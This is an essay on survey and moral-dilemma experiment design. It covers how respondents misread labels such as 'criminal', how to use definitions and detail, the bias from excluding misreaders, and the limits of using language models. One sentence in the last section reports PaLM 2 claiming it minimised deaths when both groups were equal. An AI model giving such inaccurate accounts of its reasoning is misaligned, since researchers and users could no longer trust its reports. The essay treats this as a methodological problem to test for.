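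Not all the wrong answers came from misreading the question. One Korean speaker understood it but chose the answer they thought a grandmother would give. Respondents to a moral dilemma might similarly answer as they think a typical driver would, so it is worth asking them whose view they gave.

### Are optional definitions enough?

Once researchers know that people misread a label, they could offer a definition to anyone who wants one. In Conrad and Schober's laboratory experiments with receipts and floor plans, telephone respondents asked for a definition in 47% of the complicated cases. Web respondents, who only had to click, did so in 83% of these cases if the researchers had told them that they needed definitions to be sure of understanding correctly, but in only 23% if the researchers had just told them that definitions were available.

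Clicking for a definition takes less effort than asking an interviewer, and nobody is there to think the respondent ignorant. But people who were only told about the definitions still clicked for them less often than telephone respondents asked for them, so effort and embarrassment can't be the main obstacles. Most people apparently didn't suspect that they needed a definition.

Optional definitions are therefore not enough. Suppose that 30% of respondents would misread "criminal", that they click a definition button as often as people did in these experiments, and that everyone who clicks then reads the word correctly. A button with no explanation would reduce misreading to 23%, and a button with a clear instruction would reduce it to 5%. The Moral Machine's "see description" button had no explanation.

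It is safer to show the definition to everyone, preferably in place of the label. In a household survey, most people would read a definition they didn't need, but in a dilemma every respondent has to interpret "criminal", and "a man with a conviction for burglary" is only a few words longer. However, the result then applies only to burglars, not to criminals in general.

### Changing the label

Designers can sometimes replace a category with a quantity. If they care about age only because younger patients have more life ahead of them, they can describe one patient as gaining 30 years from a transplant and another as gaining 8, as the kidney studies did. Respondents no longer have to estimate those years from an age. They may instead infer age from the years, however, and picture the patient with 30 years to gain as young. Someone who believes in fair innings would then favour that patient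 for a reason the designers meant to exclude. Stating both age and years gained would prevent this, but some combinations, such as a 20-year-old with five years to live, are hard to believe without an explanation.

Researchers can also correct for misread labels by using several labels for the same attribute. Suppose an experiment on status uses three pairs of people and finds the following effects, which are invented for illustration.

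| Pair | Effect of higher status |
|---|---|
| Executive and warehouse worker | 0.22 |
| Judge and court usher | 0.10 |
| Professor and university porter | 0.07 |

The average is 0.13. Using only the first pair, the researcher would have reported 0.22. Much of that may reflect beliefs specific to executives, such as that hundreds of employees depend on them. Averaging doesn't remove inferences that respondents draw from all three labels. Executives, judges and professors are all likely to be well paid, and respondents may assume they are also healthier.

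Using more labels also requires more respondents. If 1,200 choices are split equally among the pairs, each effect has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.03 if all the choices concern a single pair. The difference between 0.22 and 0.10 would then have a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. Researchers who want to know which label is unusual, and not just the average effect, will need several times as many choices.

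### Sparse or detailed descriptions?

A more ambitious correction is to describe the whole situation in detail, but experimenters disagree about whether this helps. Some argue that it gives all participants the same information, so they don't fill in missing details themselves. Others argue that each extra detail can bring up memories and associations that the experimenter doesn't control.

Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) repeated well-known political experiments in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, varying the amount of detail in two of them. In one, with about 4,500 respondents, people were more likely to support a trade deal if the United States gained more jobs than the other country. In the other, of similar size, they were more likely to support a nuclear strike if it would be more effective than conventional weapons. Adding detail reduced both effects but did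 not reverse them.

The trade experiment also compared filler, the researchers' term for detail that only makes the text longer, with charged detail, which could affect how people react to the fact being tested. Charged detail significantly reduced the effect, but filler did not. This matters for dilemmas because details that would prevent an added inference, such as "neither man has children", are charged by this definition.

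When a longer description produces a smaller effect, the added details may have removed some unwanted inferences, as background details partly did in the experiment on attacking a democracy. But people may also have overlooked the label. Brutger and colleagues found that people who read longer versions were less likely to remember the fact the experiment had varied. People who overlook a label pull the measured effect towards zero, so the longer description may give a less accurate estimate.

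Brutger and colleagues recommend sparse descriptions for testing whether an effect exists, and detailed ones for measuring how much it matters alongside people's other considerations. They tested political opinions rather than moral dilemmas, but the advice seems sensible for both. For a designer who wants to isolate one attribute, a reasonable compromise is to add only the facts that rule out inferences found in interviews, then check that people still remember the label.

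In the same study, describing a scenario as hypothetical made no detectable difference. In the nuclear experiment, using Syria, Bolivia, an invented country or an unnamed one as the target also made little difference.

### Analysing the answers of people who misread

Some misreadings will survive any redesign, so researchers can also ask respondents, after they choose, "What did you suppose the criminal had done?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and can't influence the choice. Because the choice may influence the answer, it is worth asking a random half of respondents before they choose, as Shou and Song did with probability estimates, though this may make them think about the crime more than they otherwise would.

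Researchers can then report the results separately for each reading, as in this invented example.

| What respondents pictured | Share of respondents | Spared the criminal |
|---|---|---|
| A thief | 60% | 45% |
| A violent offender | 25% | 12% |
| Something else, or nothing in particular | 15% | 40% |
| All respondents | 100% | 36% |

The breakdown is more informative than the 36%, but it doesn't prove that picturing violence made people less willing to spare him. People who dislike criminals may be quicker to imagine violent ones. To settle this, the researchers would have to randomly assign some respondents to read "convicted of theft" and others to read "convicted of assault".

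Dropping everyone who misread the label can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose respondents decide whether a car should swerve to save a pedestrian, at some risk to its passenger. Half of them read that the pedestrian is "a man" and half that he is "a criminal", by which the designers mean a violent one. In each group, half of the people are lenient and would choose to swerve 80% of the time, and the other half are strict and would do so 40% of the time. The label doesn't affect anyone's choice, so 60% choose to swerve in both groups.

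Now suppose that nobody misreads "a man", but half of the lenient people picture the criminal as a shoplifter. If the researchers drop those people, 25 lenient and 50 strict people remain out of every 100 who read "a criminal", and 53% of those 75 swerve. That is 7 percentage points lower than in the "a man" version, so the researchers would report that people value a criminal's life less. Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, but they are no longer comparable once the researchers drop people from only one of them.

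Uneven losses of this kind are likely. In the experiments by Brutger and colleagues, the version people read affected how well they remembered it, so a memory test would exclude more people from one version than from another. If researchers instead asked a leading question, such as "Did you picture someone violent?", and dropped everyone who said yes, Conrad and colleagues' results suggest that they would lose more people without degrees, whether or not those people had misread anything.

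A safer method is to test respondents' understanding on a practice scenario before they see the randomly chosen label. Any exclusions then affect both versions equally, although the remaining sample may no longer represent the public. Otherwise, researchers can keep everyone in the main analysis, report the share of misreadings, and calculate the range in which the intended effect could lie.

### Which steps work with language models?

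Several of these steps are easier with a language model than with people. Researchers can ask it to paraphrase a dilemma, describe the person "criminal" refers to, and judge the same scenario with a dozen different labels, each in a separate conversation. They can include definitions in every prompt instead of relying on a button. They can also test each added fact separately, which could bore human participants.

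A model's report of how it read a label is weak evidence unless something else supports it. Cognitive interviews rely on people's ability to report thoughts they have just had. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), researchers who evaluate simulated survey respondents implicitly assume that a model's answers arise as people's do, through stages such as understanding the question and forming a judgement. But a model's explanation is also generated text, and it may only repeat a reason that people often give for such a choice. It can also fail to match the facts of the case, as when PaLM 2 claimed to have minimised deaths in scenarios where both groups were the same size.

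Researchers can test a model's explanation by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a model sacrifices the criminal in 80 of 100 scenarios and gives the reason that he might attack someone else. Researchers could run the scenarios again with an added sentence saying that he will never commit another crime, and then with an equally long but irrelevant sentence in its place. If the model still sacrifices him in about 80 scenarios with either sentence, the risk of another attack probably didn't decide its choice. If the number falls to 45 with the first sentence and stays near 80 with the second, the explanation has some support.

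Language models also can't replace people in testing how people read a label. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) concluded that using models to simulate survey respondents replaces neither a pilot study nor a pretest. Even when given real people's profiles, the models predicted answers less accurately than other respondents' answers did, and adding more simulated respondents did not reduce the error. The answers of one class of model also varied far less than people's, with a typical spread 24% to 59% as large. A pretest has to find the minority who picture a bank robber, and a simulation with too little variety could easily miss them.
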